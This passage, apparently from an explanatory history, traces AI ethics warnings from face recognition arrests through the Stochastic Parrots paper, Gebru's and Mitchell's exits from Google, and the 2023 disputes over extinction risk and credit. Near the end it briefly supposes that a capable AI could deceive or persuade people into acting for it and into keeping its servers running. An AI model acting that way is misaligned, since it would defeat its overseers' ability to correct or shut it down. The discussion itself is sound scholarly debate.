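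Police procedure also contributed to Williams's wrongful arrest. Investigators showed his photograph to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and they treated her choice as confirmation. A more accurate algorithm would have made the false match less likely but would not have corrected that procedure. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after another false match. By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States.

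Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or put a suspect in a photo line-up without other evidence. They must also review every case since 2017 in which they used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

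## 2019 to 2021: warnings about language models and the dismissals at Google

Engineers measure the size of a language model by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. From about 2018 they found that models kept improving as they were made larger and trained on more text, and companies began competing to build the largest. The warnings started soon afterwards, about two years before Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their colleagues published the Stochastic Parrots paper.

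### Warnings before the Stochastic Parrots paper

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It released only a much smaller version, warning that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or flood social media with abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers, including Anima Anandkumar of the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of creating hype. But OpenAI had named specific harms and withheld the full model for nine months because of them. Dario Amodei, one of GPT-2's creators, had co-written a well-known agenda for AI safety research in 2016, so this early warning about language models came partly from AI safety researchers.

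That June Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts published estimates of the carbon dioxide emissions from training such models. They ran several models for up to a day, measured the power their machines drew, and multiplied it by published training times, the typical overhead of a data centre and the average emissions of American electricity. Their highest figure was 284 tonnes, for a procedure in which a computer searches through many possible model designs. They estimated that one training run of BERT, Google's language model, emitted about as much as one passenger's return flight between New York and San Francisco.

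In September 2019 Emily Sheng and colleagues had GPT-2 finish sentences they had begun. In their published examples, a woman worked as a prostitute, a Black man as a pimp and a white man as a police officer and a judge. The researchers had selected these examples, but the differences remained when people rated how favourably a larger sample portrayed each group.

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper that also discussed misuse, bias and energy use. Two months later Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people on separate islands and learns which signals tend to follow which, until it can pass for one of them. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to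 make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has learned only patterns in the signals and has no experience of the things they refer to. Critics reply that text contains a great deal of information about the world, and that predicting text well may require a system to model some of what the text describes.

In December 2020 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, and colleagues from several institutions showed that GPT-2 could leak its training data. They had it produce a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 passages it might have memorised and confirmed that it had memorised 604 of them. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. They also found that larger models memorised more.

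### Six warnings

Gebru asked Bender in September 2020 whether she had written anything on the ethics of language models. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reviewed other people's findings and argued from them against ever larger models, but reported no experiments of their own. They gave six main warnings, some much more firmly than others.

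1. Large models cost a lot of energy and money, and many of the people who bear the cost get no benefit. The authors presented this as already true. They repeated the figure of 284 tonnes, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They asked, without answering, whether people in the Maldives should pay the environmental price of English models. They called it possible that running a model would use far more energy than training it. As remedies, they wanted researchers to report their energy use and judge models partly on efficiency, and they passed on Strubell's call for governments to fund shared computing.

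2. Text from the internet does not represent everyone, and very large collections are too big to document afterwards. This too they stated as fact. OpenAI had gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. The makers of another collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, and the authors had no doubt that this also reduced the influence of websites by and for gay and transgender people. They called it a risk that models would preserve old attitudes after society had moved on. Their remedy was to choose what goes into a collection and gather only as much as the budget allows people to document.

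3. Models absorb prejudice from their training text and pass it on. For existing models the authors considered this well established. About the future they made their clearest prediction, that models "will reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input". They also saw a risk that such text would end up in the training data of later models. They doubted that audits could find every bias, because automatic toxicity scores are themselves unreliable for minority groups and an auditor must already know which groups to check. They recommended consulting the people a system might harm before building it, using methods that Batya Friedman, co-author of the 1996 article on bias, had helped to develop.

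4. Readers mistake fluent text for the words of someone who means them. The authors said flatly that the models understand nothing. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability and, in their view, without reference to meaning. The resulting harm they described as a risk, with one real case. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". They asked developers to treat the imitation of human beings as an ethical bright line and to study its effects beforehand.

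5. People could use the models to deceive others or to extract private information. The authors called most of this possible. Extremists could fill recruitment forums with invented supporters, for example, and students could order automatic term papers. The leaking of personal data had already happened in Carlini's experiments. Their remedies were mostly questions, such as whether developers could put a detectable mark in synthetic text and whether policy could regulate its use. They also suggested that teams imagine a project's failure in advance and work out what might have caused it.

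6. Work on ever larger models diverts researchers from better approaches. The authors treated the lost time as a present cost, and found that about 26 percent of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT. Whether the work would lead anywhere they left as a question, asking if the field had been "led down the garden path". They wanted more research on how machines pass tests and on methods that need less data.

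Bender and colleagues asked researchers who build language technology to weigh these risks before going further, but did not propose a ban. Apart from the general prediction about bias, they rarely said how much harm to expect or by when, so their warnings are harder to assess than an audit of a named product. They wrote nothing about machines escaping human control, so the paper cannot support a claim that they warned of it before Turing or Bostrom.

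### Review, argument and a memorable name

Every item on the list had a precedent. The table gives an earlier warning about language models for each.

| Warning | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| 1. Energy and money | Strubell and colleagues, June 2019 |
| 2. Unrepresentative, undocumented data | OpenAI's published notes on GPT-3, 2020 |
| 3. Encoded bias | Sheng and colleagues, September 2019 |
| 4. Fluency mistaken for meaning | Bender and Koller, July 2020 |
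| 5. Misuse | OpenAI, February 2019 |
| 6. Misdirected research | Bender and Koller, July 2020 |

Gebru and Bender had set some of the precedents themselves, each proposing standard ways of documenting training data in 2018. Bender also made a narrower claim for the paper than its admirers sometimes do. According to the Environmental News Network, she described it as the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks. Kahn (2020) pointed out in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this* that OpenAI had already discussed bias and environmental harm in its GPT-3 paper. But that paper introduced a model OpenAI had just built, whereas Bender and colleagues asked whether anyone needed to build bigger ones and argued that size itself was the common cause of the problems.

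Yoav Goldberg, an Israeli computer scientist who works on language, objected in January 2021 that size was the wrong target, because smaller models trained on similar text would cause most of the same harms. He has a point about bias, since the admissions program at St George's was tiny and still copied its makers' prejudice closely. Size matters more for the other warnings. Bigger models cost more to train, need more text than anyone can read, and produce more convincing output, and in Carlini's experiments they leaked more of their training text.

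Another early critique, *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), attacked the paper as advocacy that listed harms without weighing benefits, but conceded that misuse would probably increase unless people asked such ethical questions. The published *Stochastic Parrots* paper does discuss one benefit at some length, better automatic captions for deaf people, and argues that larger models may not be the only way to get them.

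In December 2021 DeepMind, which like Google belongs to Alphabet, published a longer survey by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. It described 21 risks from language models in six groups. Many overlapped with the Stochastic Parrots list, but the survey also covered false information, effects on jobs and users' tendency to confide in chatbots. DeepMind released it on the same day as Gopher, its own 280-billion-parameter model. Alphabet was evidently willing to let its researchers publish a list of the dangers, and Weidinger and colleagues did not ask the company to stop making its models bigger.

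### How Gebru left Google

Google had a large stake in language models. It had put its model BERT into its search engine in 2019 and made BERT run best on its own chips, which it rented to customers. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that 40 Google employees met in September 2020 to discuss the future of language models and invited nobody from Gebru and Mitchell's team. Bender brought a graduate student into the new paper, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other colleagues. In October Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about the paper. He replied that it was outside his expertise but that he would learn from reading it.

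On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice president, told Gebru in a video meeting to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a list of objections to read to Gebru but not send her, and he read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's notes, the anonymous reviewers thought the paper too casual and too bleak, and claimed that Google had designed its own uses of the technology to avoid the problems. Gebru wrote a six-page reply titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". On Monday 30 November Kacholia answered by asking her to confirm that she had carried out the order.

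Gebru sent two emails the next day. In the first, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process for later papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after making arrangements for her team. She sent the second to a mailing list for women at Google Brain, the laboratory where she worked, and Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In it, she told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, saying they made no difference, and to consider outside pressure on the company, such as from Congress.

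Kacholia replied on the evening of 2 December that Google would not meet Gebru's conditions. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of the email to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru learned of the decision when one of her staff asked whether she had resigned. She announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. In the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020), she called the treatment of her paper "the most fundamental silencing".

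Dean gave Google's version to employees the following morning. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that they had received approval and submitted it before the reviewers could respond. He said the reviewers later found it below the company's standard, and that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google told her who they were. He presented her departure as a resignation that Google respected. Gebru had described the review differently two days earlier, in her email to the mailing list. She wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. For two months, she wrote, those staff had only asked her for updates.

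In both accounts, Gebru set conditions and said she would leave if Google refused them. The accounts differ on whether to call the result a resignation or a dismissal. It was much closer to a dismissal than to an accepted resignation, because she had proposed to leave at a later date and Google ended her employment immediately, giving her conduct as the reason.

Google's reasons are harder to establish. Simonite could not find out who decided to stop the paper. Some employees suspected Google was protecting its search and advertising businesses, and others suspected a turf war with groups that worked more closely with product teams. Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. Google said managers had withheld the written feedback because they feared she would spread it around the company, and one of its researchers told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". A writer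 on the linguistics blog Language Log noted in the post *Stochastic parrots* that Simonite seemed to have relied mainly on Gebru and Mitchell's side, but he still found the published paper so bland that he could not see why Google had minded it.

### Dean's objection to the paper

Dean's main scientific complaint was that the authors had left out relevant research. He wrote that they discussed the environmental impact of large models without mentioning later work that made models far more efficient, and bias without mentioning recent methods of reducing it. The draft had 128 references. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*, the authors mentioned several attempts to make models smaller and cheaper and to measure their biases, but argued that these had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company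 had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

Dean was right about one number, Strubell's emissions estimate of 284 tonnes. In April 2021 he and a group led by David Patterson published new estimates, based on Google's own records, that put it at about 88 times too high for the search Google had actually run. Strubell had assumed typical hardware and a search using full-sized models, whereas Google had used efficient data centres and a small stand-in model. Bender and colleagues had repeated the figure in March without questioning it. But Patterson's group also estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted about 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure, so emissions from large models were becoming as high as Bender and colleagues had feared.

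A reviewer could reasonably have asked for a correction on this point. Authors normally revise their papers in response to such requests, and Bender said publicly that she was open to adding references. Reviewers for the FAccT conference accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

Google was also controlling other papers more closely. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that the company had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year and had asked researchers in at least three cases not to present its technology negatively. Employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that the policy began in June, well before the dispute with Gebru. Carlini also complained in an internal email that, after Gebru left, company lawyers had toned down a paper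 on language models and removed references to Google's own technology.

### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell was sure that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's removal, and she called it a terrible decision in an email to the company. She then used a script to search her work email for notes on incidents that might prove discrimination. In January 2021 Google locked her account. The company told Fortune (2021) that its systems had detected an account copying thousands of files and sharing them with several people outside Google.

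Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after a five-week investigation. The company told Axios that she had violated its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

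Both statements could be true, since she may have broken the rules while collecting evidence of discrimination. Google did not publish its findings, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the violations were. Her case is weaker evidence than Gebru's that Google punished people for the paper because, although she co-wrote it, she lost her job after trying to document how the company had treated a colleague.

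### The petition and Google's changes

The petition against Gebru's dismissal accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship" and, according to Gizmodo, called on it to commit to research that honours its own AI principles. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) describes a letter in which Gebru's former team went further, asking Google to remove Kacholia from their line of management, apologise, offer Gebru a more senior post and publicly commit to academic integrity.

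Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised an inquiry, which ended on the day Google dismissed Mitchell. The company kept the findings secret. Dean apologized and told employees that Google should have handled the matter "with more sensitivity". According to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), Google would tie the pay of vice presidents partly to diversity goals, hire more people to work on retaining staff, adopt new procedures for sensitive departures and simplify its process for publishing research. It had also put all its responsible AI teams under Marian Croak, a respected Black engineering executive with no background in AI ethics.

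These measures dealt mainly with diversity and with how people leave the company. According to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), which drew on a recorded staff meeting, Google Research executives promised that new procedures for reviewing publications would be in place before July and were testing a questionnaire to assess the risk of each project. A source at Google told Simonite that future papers on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. That could make the rules clearer, but it would also give product teams more say over papers that criticise their products.

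Google faced some consequences outside the company. FAccT's organisers dropped it as a sponsor, Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 Google grant, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai. Bengio resigned after 14 years at Google and joined Apple. Gebru founded an independent research institute in December 2021, and Mitchell joined the AI company Hugging Face.

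### A famous paper and an unchanged course

Few AI research papers have received as much notice as "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and Google was largely responsible. Mitchell had expected readers to find it boring. An academic who saw the submitted version thought it "middle of the road", and VentureBeat wrote in the week of Gebru's departure that the paper covered well-understood problems. Without the dispute, specialists would probably have read it as a useful review, and few other people would have heard of it.

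"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was widely noticed, but it did not bring agreement about the risks of ever larger language models. The largest 2019 model in its table had 8.3 billion parameters. By publication, the table also included Switch-C, a Google model from January 2021 with 1.57 trillion. Switch-C uses only some of its parameters for each word, so the comparison exaggerates the growth in computing. In May 2021 Google announced that language models would play a larger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

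Google's managers therefore noticed the warning but went on with the plans it criticised. The paper's less demanding proposals did somewhat better. Dean and Patterson's group published energy figures for Google's models and urged other researchers to do the same, and several laboratories began to publish notes on the limits of their systems, as Mitchell and Gebru had proposed in 2019. How far the warnings came true has to be judged from later evidence.

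### Cuts at Twitter, Microsoft and OpenAI

Other companies later cut their ethics teams, though their stated reasons were financial or organisational. At Twitter, Rumman Chowdhury led a team that audited the company's algorithms. In 2021 the team found that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white people over Black people and women over men, and the company largely stopped using it. In November 2022, a week after buying Twitter, Elon Musk laid off about half of its staff, including Chowdhury and nearly all of her team.

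Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. The company cut the team to seven in a reorganisation in October 2022 and dismissed the remaining members in March 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who first reported the dismissals, had a recording in which an executive told the team that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept a separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company.

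Neither case closely resembles Gebru's. Musk dismissed thousands of people who had never criticised an algorithm, and nobody has shown that Microsoft was punishing the team for a particular warning. But the cuts show that companies could treat this work as dispensable while they were rushing language models into products.

AI safety researchers have since had similar experiences. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling machines smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A month earlier, the company had dismissed a member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information. He says a memo he sent to the board about poor security was a major reason, and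 OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his dismissal.

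## March to August 2023: the claim is made and credit is disputed

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter. Its staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a halt if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, and 27,565 people had signed it by 5 May.

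### An unwelcome citation

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks to society and humanity. A footnote cites twelve works as evidence, including the Stochastic Parrots paper, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Laura Weidinger's survey of risks from language models. The institute's staff were using both AI ethics and existential risk literature to support one claim. They also combined the two in the text, asking whether people should let machines spread propaganda, which Bender and her co-authors had discussed, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation, which her paper had not mentioned.

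Bender objected on Twitter almost immediately. She thought the letter fed the hype around AI while appearing to warn about it. She claimed to have warned about language models earlier, writing that "we wrote a whole paper in late 2020" about them (quoted in Fortune, 2023). She added that the risks had always come from concentrated power, reproduced prejudice, and damage to the natural environment and to the information people rely on, never from AI being too powerful.

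On 31 March Gebru and her three co-authors on the paper published a joint statement, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, through her research institute, DAIR. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the letter and that the press had welcomed it. They called the imagined AI utopia or apocalypse a dangerous distraction and argued that accountability lies with the people who build the systems, in a passage that Axbom (2023) shared in *I also urge you to read this just-published message*. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

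According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they did endorse several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that distinguish synthetic media from real media, and said they had proposed them in 2021. This slightly overstates their priority, because they had asked in the 2021 paper whether developers could watermark synthetic text, and other researchers had worked on the idea before them.

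Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the footnote in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said a citation meant only that the cited authors endorsed that one sentence, not the whole letter. The Stochastic Parrots paper did not endorse even that sentence, because its authors agreed that language models pose serious risks to society but denied that the models understood anything, let alone that their intelligence competed with a person's. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the footnote also cites, had a similar complaint. She had written about how existing AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change, and she told Reuters that it could do so without reaching human-level intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whom the footnote cites as well, stood by the letter.

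The institute cited the paper first among its evidence, but the authors complained that they had been used to support someone else's warning. Scientists in priority disputes usually complain that someone used their work without naming them.

The Future of Life Institute answered its critics the same day. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff called discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers deeply concerning, and wrote that people could address these problems and the risks of advanced AI together. They thanked the scholars who had brought these harms to light but named none of them. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had already criticised the letter point by point in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They accepted that long-term risks deserve thought but also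 made the distraction argument.

### Hinton's answers to CNN and Rolling Stone

Hinton had not signed the pause letter. On 2 May, the day after news broke of his departure from Google, he explained on CNN that a halt in America would not stop the work in China (Korn, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*). He described himself as a scientist who had "suddenly realized" that these systems were getting smarter than people.

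The interviewer, Jake Tapper, reminded Hinton that Google had forced Gebru out, and asked whether he wished he had stood behind such whistleblowers more. Tapper took Gebru for a man, and Hinton corrected him. According to CNN's transcript (2023), Hinton then said that "they were rather different concerns from mine" and that it was "easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first". He said their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as his own, which he summed up as "the idea of these things getting more intelligent than us and taking over". He did not say whether he wished he had supported the whistleblowers more.

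Margaret Mitchell objected the next day. She told O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out during a decade of influence at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She considered it a privilege to worry about something further off while skipping over the discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography that were already hurting people.

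Whittaker was harsher, calling Hinton's press appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour" in her interview with Fast Company. She argued that people inside a company can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that support from prominent colleagues makes it safer. A famous researcher who stays silent while the company punishes others is therefore, in her view, tacitly endorsing the punishment. She had not seen Hinton support her either when she organised Google employees against a contract to analyse images from military drones. She granted that speaking out after leaving was easier, but not that it was more effective, because employees who stay can refuse together to do the work.

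In August, Hinton defended his silence in the Rolling Stone feature that Rolling Stone India reprinted. He said that he had had no dealings with Gebru at Google and that colleagues he trusted disagreed about her dismissal, so he decided not to comment publicly. That is a reasonable ground for staying out of the argument over why she lost her job, but a weaker one for saying nothing about the order to withdraw the paper or remove its Google employees' names, which Google did not deny giving. On the day his departure became public, Hinton had written on Twitter that Google "has acted very responsibly".

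The magazine asked whether he stood by his answer to CNN, and he said he did. He considered the possibility that digital intelligence would "replace us as the apex intelligence" to be "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

### Two meanings of "existential"

The word "existential" caused some of the anger. Hinton used it for a danger to humanity as a whole. Whittaker and Lorena O'Neil, who wrote the Rolling Stone feature, used it for harm that can wreck a person's life. O'Neil's article includes such a case, from research by Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics and her colleagues. An older Black woman in Los Angeles, whom they call Mellow, needed housing. Caseworkers entered her details into a matching system and told her that her score on a "vulnerability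 index" made her ineligible. Several appeals failed before she cornered a city official at a public event and got a review.

Whittaker also denied that a machine takeover was a real danger. She saw no evidence that large models had a spark of consciousness, and she pointed out that people could still unplug the servers. But the argument that Russell illustrates with King Midas depends on a very capable machine having the wrong objective, not on its being conscious. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the pause letter, argues along the same lines. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he adds that such a machine would not need robots, because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. It might also persuade or deceive them into leaving the servers on.

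This disagreement affects who deserves credit. If Whittaker is right about the danger, the press gave Hinton front-page coverage for a false alarm, and it hardly matters who raised it first. If Häggström is right, the press was late in reporting something important, and the ethics researchers have to argue that it should have reported their subject as well.

### From the extinction statement to the Rolling Stone feature

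On 8 May, a group of women and non-binary people "of the global majority", meaning people who are not white, complained in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023) that technology executives and their publicity departments had defined press coverage of the risks for far too long. They asked journalists to consult more experts like themselves.

The Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement on 30 May. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who now ran Anthropic. It had no footnotes, so the issue of misused citations did not arise. Bender responded with an image from *Scooby-Doo*, the cartoon in which villains disguise themselves as monsters. Bender, quoted by Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that the signatories were pointing at a monster to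 distract people from what companies were doing, such as taking data, wasting energy and spreading prejudice. Goudarzi asked the people making the technology why they kept releasing and improving something they feared so much.

In July, Bender published an essay objecting to the word "schism", which journalists were using for the quarrel. The same month, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson observed in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

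O'Neil's feature, *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI*, appeared on 12 August. She profiled Gebru, Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Gangadharan, and contrasted their work with the warnings of the "AI Doomers", a nickname for those who feared extinction. The article is the fullest popular version of the claim that AI ethics researchers warned first. But after quoting the extinction statement, O'Neil asked how "that risk" would have changed if people had listened to Gebru, who had not warned of extinction.

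"Stochastic Parrots" had asked researchers to think hard before building ever larger models. If the companies had stopped building larger models in 2021, the systems that alarmed Hinton in 2023 would probably have arrived later or not at all. The paper's advice would therefore have served Hinton's purpose too, although its authors reject his reasons.

### The argument that others took the credit

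What O'Neil described is best known as the Matilda effect, the tendency to credit women's scientific work to men. The historian Margaret Rossiter named it in 1993 after Matilda Joslyn Gage, a nineteenth-century suffragist who had written about forgotten women inventors. Rossiter meant the term as a companion to Merton's Matthew effect. Merton's own 1968 paper on the Matthew effect was an example of the problem, because it drew heavily on interviews by Harriet Zuckerman, and he later admitted that she should have been its co-author. A more famous example is the physicist Lise Meitner, who helped discover and explain nuclear fission but did not share the Nobel Prize that her collaborator Otto Hahn received for it.

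Bias can lower a woman's standing even if nobody takes her work. In 2013 Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick and two colleagues asked 243 young communication researchers to rate summaries of conference papers, which appeared under either men's or women's names. The raters judged the science to be better when the names were men's, particularly on subjects they associated with men. The experiment makes Whittaker's complaint about who seems "easy to ignore" plausible, though it cannot show what journalists were thinking in May 2023.

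Katlyn Turner, Danielle Wood and Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT made a more specific argument in *The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook*, published in January 2021, weeks after Gebru lost her job. "Misogynoir" is the scholar Moya Bailey's word for the particular contempt that Black women face. Turner and her colleagues described a recurring pattern. When a Black woman's work challenges powerful people, they first disbelieve and dismiss her, then make her doubt herself and discredit her, and finally rewrite the history and erase her from it. Google's treatment of Gebru was one of the paper's main examples.

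The essay predates Hinton's departure from Google by more than two years, so it also works as a forecast. The early stages it describes fit what had already happened to Gebru, because Dean had told Google's staff that her paper fell below the company's standard. O'Neil and Whittaker thought they saw the last stage in 2023, when reporters presented Hinton as the insider who had broken ranks. There is a good deal of evidence on whether anyone had erased Gebru.

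### Citations, prizes and press coverage

Researchers have cited both *Gender Shades* and the Stochastic Parrots paper thousands of times. The American Dialect Society chose "stochastic parrot" as its AI-related word of the year for 2023. *Nature* put Gebru among the ten people who shaped science in 2021, and *Time* named her one of the 100 most influential people of 2022, as the host of Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* told the audience. *Time*'s September 2023 list of 100 influential people in AI included Gebru, Bender and Buolamwini alongside Hinton and Yudkowsky.

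Journalists also covered Gebru and Bender both before and after the 2023 warnings, which makes it hard to call their treatment erasure. Gebru's dismissal was international news, and *Time* profiled her in January 2022 in *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI*. Weil wrote a long profile of Bender for *New York* magazine in March 2023, shortly before the pause letter came out. Three weeks after Hinton made the front page, Fortune (2023) covered Gebru's call for regulation and mentioned the dispute at Google.

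Hinton got more attention in a few days than most researchers get in a career. Between 1 and 9 May he spoke to *The New York Times*, CNN and public television, and at a conference at MIT. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), the presenter introduced him as someone who thought the threat might be more urgent than climate change. He later won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, but as Bennett and Cuevas note, it was for research on artificial intelligence and not for any warning, so it supports the complaint less than it first seems to. John Hopfield, who shared the prize, had signed the pause letter. The prize did make Hinton's warnings news again, which is close to Merton's Matthew effect. Fortune (2024) gave much of its coverage to his fear that machines could take over.

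The clearest example of missing credit comes from two years earlier and does not involve Hinton. In May 2021 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on racial bias in face recognition without mentioning Buolamwini, Gebru or Raji. Buolamwini said she had spent hours helping its producers. The comparison with Meitner is much fairer in this case, because the report covered the harm the women had measured.

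The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why No One Wants AI Ethics Anymore* offers a rival explanation for why the public listened to Hinton. It argues that by mocking language models as parrots, the ethics researchers lost the trust of people who found the models impressive, so their sound points about power and bias went unheard. This may be true of some engineers and enthusiasts, but it fits the general press poorly, because "stochastic parrot" was the phrase that made Bender widely known.

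The claim that Gebru and her colleagues had their credit stolen is therefore weak if it means they went unrecognised, but stronger if it means they got too little recognition compared with Hinton. They were recognised mostly by readers who already followed AI, while Hinton reached people who did not. His fame, his former employer and the drama of an inventor regretting his work could explain that difference without any prejudice, and the evidence does not show how much prejudice contributed.

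### Who arrived late

The people who warned of extinction had very different histories, but O'Neil described them as a single group of powerful men who had only just spoken up.

Hinton fits the description best. He told interviewers that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, according to Fortune (2023). The switch was mainly about timing. In 2015 he had told *The New Yorker* that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and he told CNN nearly the same thing in 2023. But in 2015 he did not expect such machines before 2070, and he carried on with his research and saw no need to campaign on the issue.

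Nobody can fairly say the same of Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Both had published on the danger from superintelligent machines by 2003, fifteen years before *Gender Shades*. If the press gave Hinton credit that others deserved, Yudkowsky and Bostrom have the strongest claim to it, since he gave the same warning they had. Both are men, and Yudkowsky has no university degree, which suggests that prestige may explain who got the credit as much as gender does.

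Altman, too, had warned years earlier. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The better complaint against him and Amodei is Goudarzi's, that they were building the technology they warned about. That complaint does not apply to Bostrom, who did not run a laboratory. Bengio's case also differs, because he had warned about nearer-term harms before he warned about extinction.

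Hinton's reply that he and Gebru had "different concerns" answers the charge of taking her ideas as far as takeover is concerned, but it does not cover everything he said that week. Korn reported that he had also told *The New York Times* that AI might eliminate jobs and that many people would soon "not be able to know what is true anymore". Bender and her co-authors had written about synthetic text as a tool of deception two years earlier, and OpenAI had done so two years before them. On these points Hinton was repeating a familiar warning, and the people who had given it could reasonably wish that reporters had mentioned them.

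### Was there ever one field?

In her July essay "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", Bender argued that AI ethics and the movement worried about extinction had never been one field, so they could not have split. If she is right, Hinton and his allies had always been outsiders to her field, and reporters had no reason to treat them as authorities on the harms she studied.

The history mostly supports her. One line of work runs from Good through Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and the other from Weizenbaum and Gandy through Friedman and Nissenbaum. Writers in one line seldom built on work in the other. When Amodei and his colleagues set out an agenda for AI safety research in 2016, they named fairness, privacy and transparency as important problems but left them to others. By 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, were already writing about bridging the gap between near-term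 and long-term concerns.

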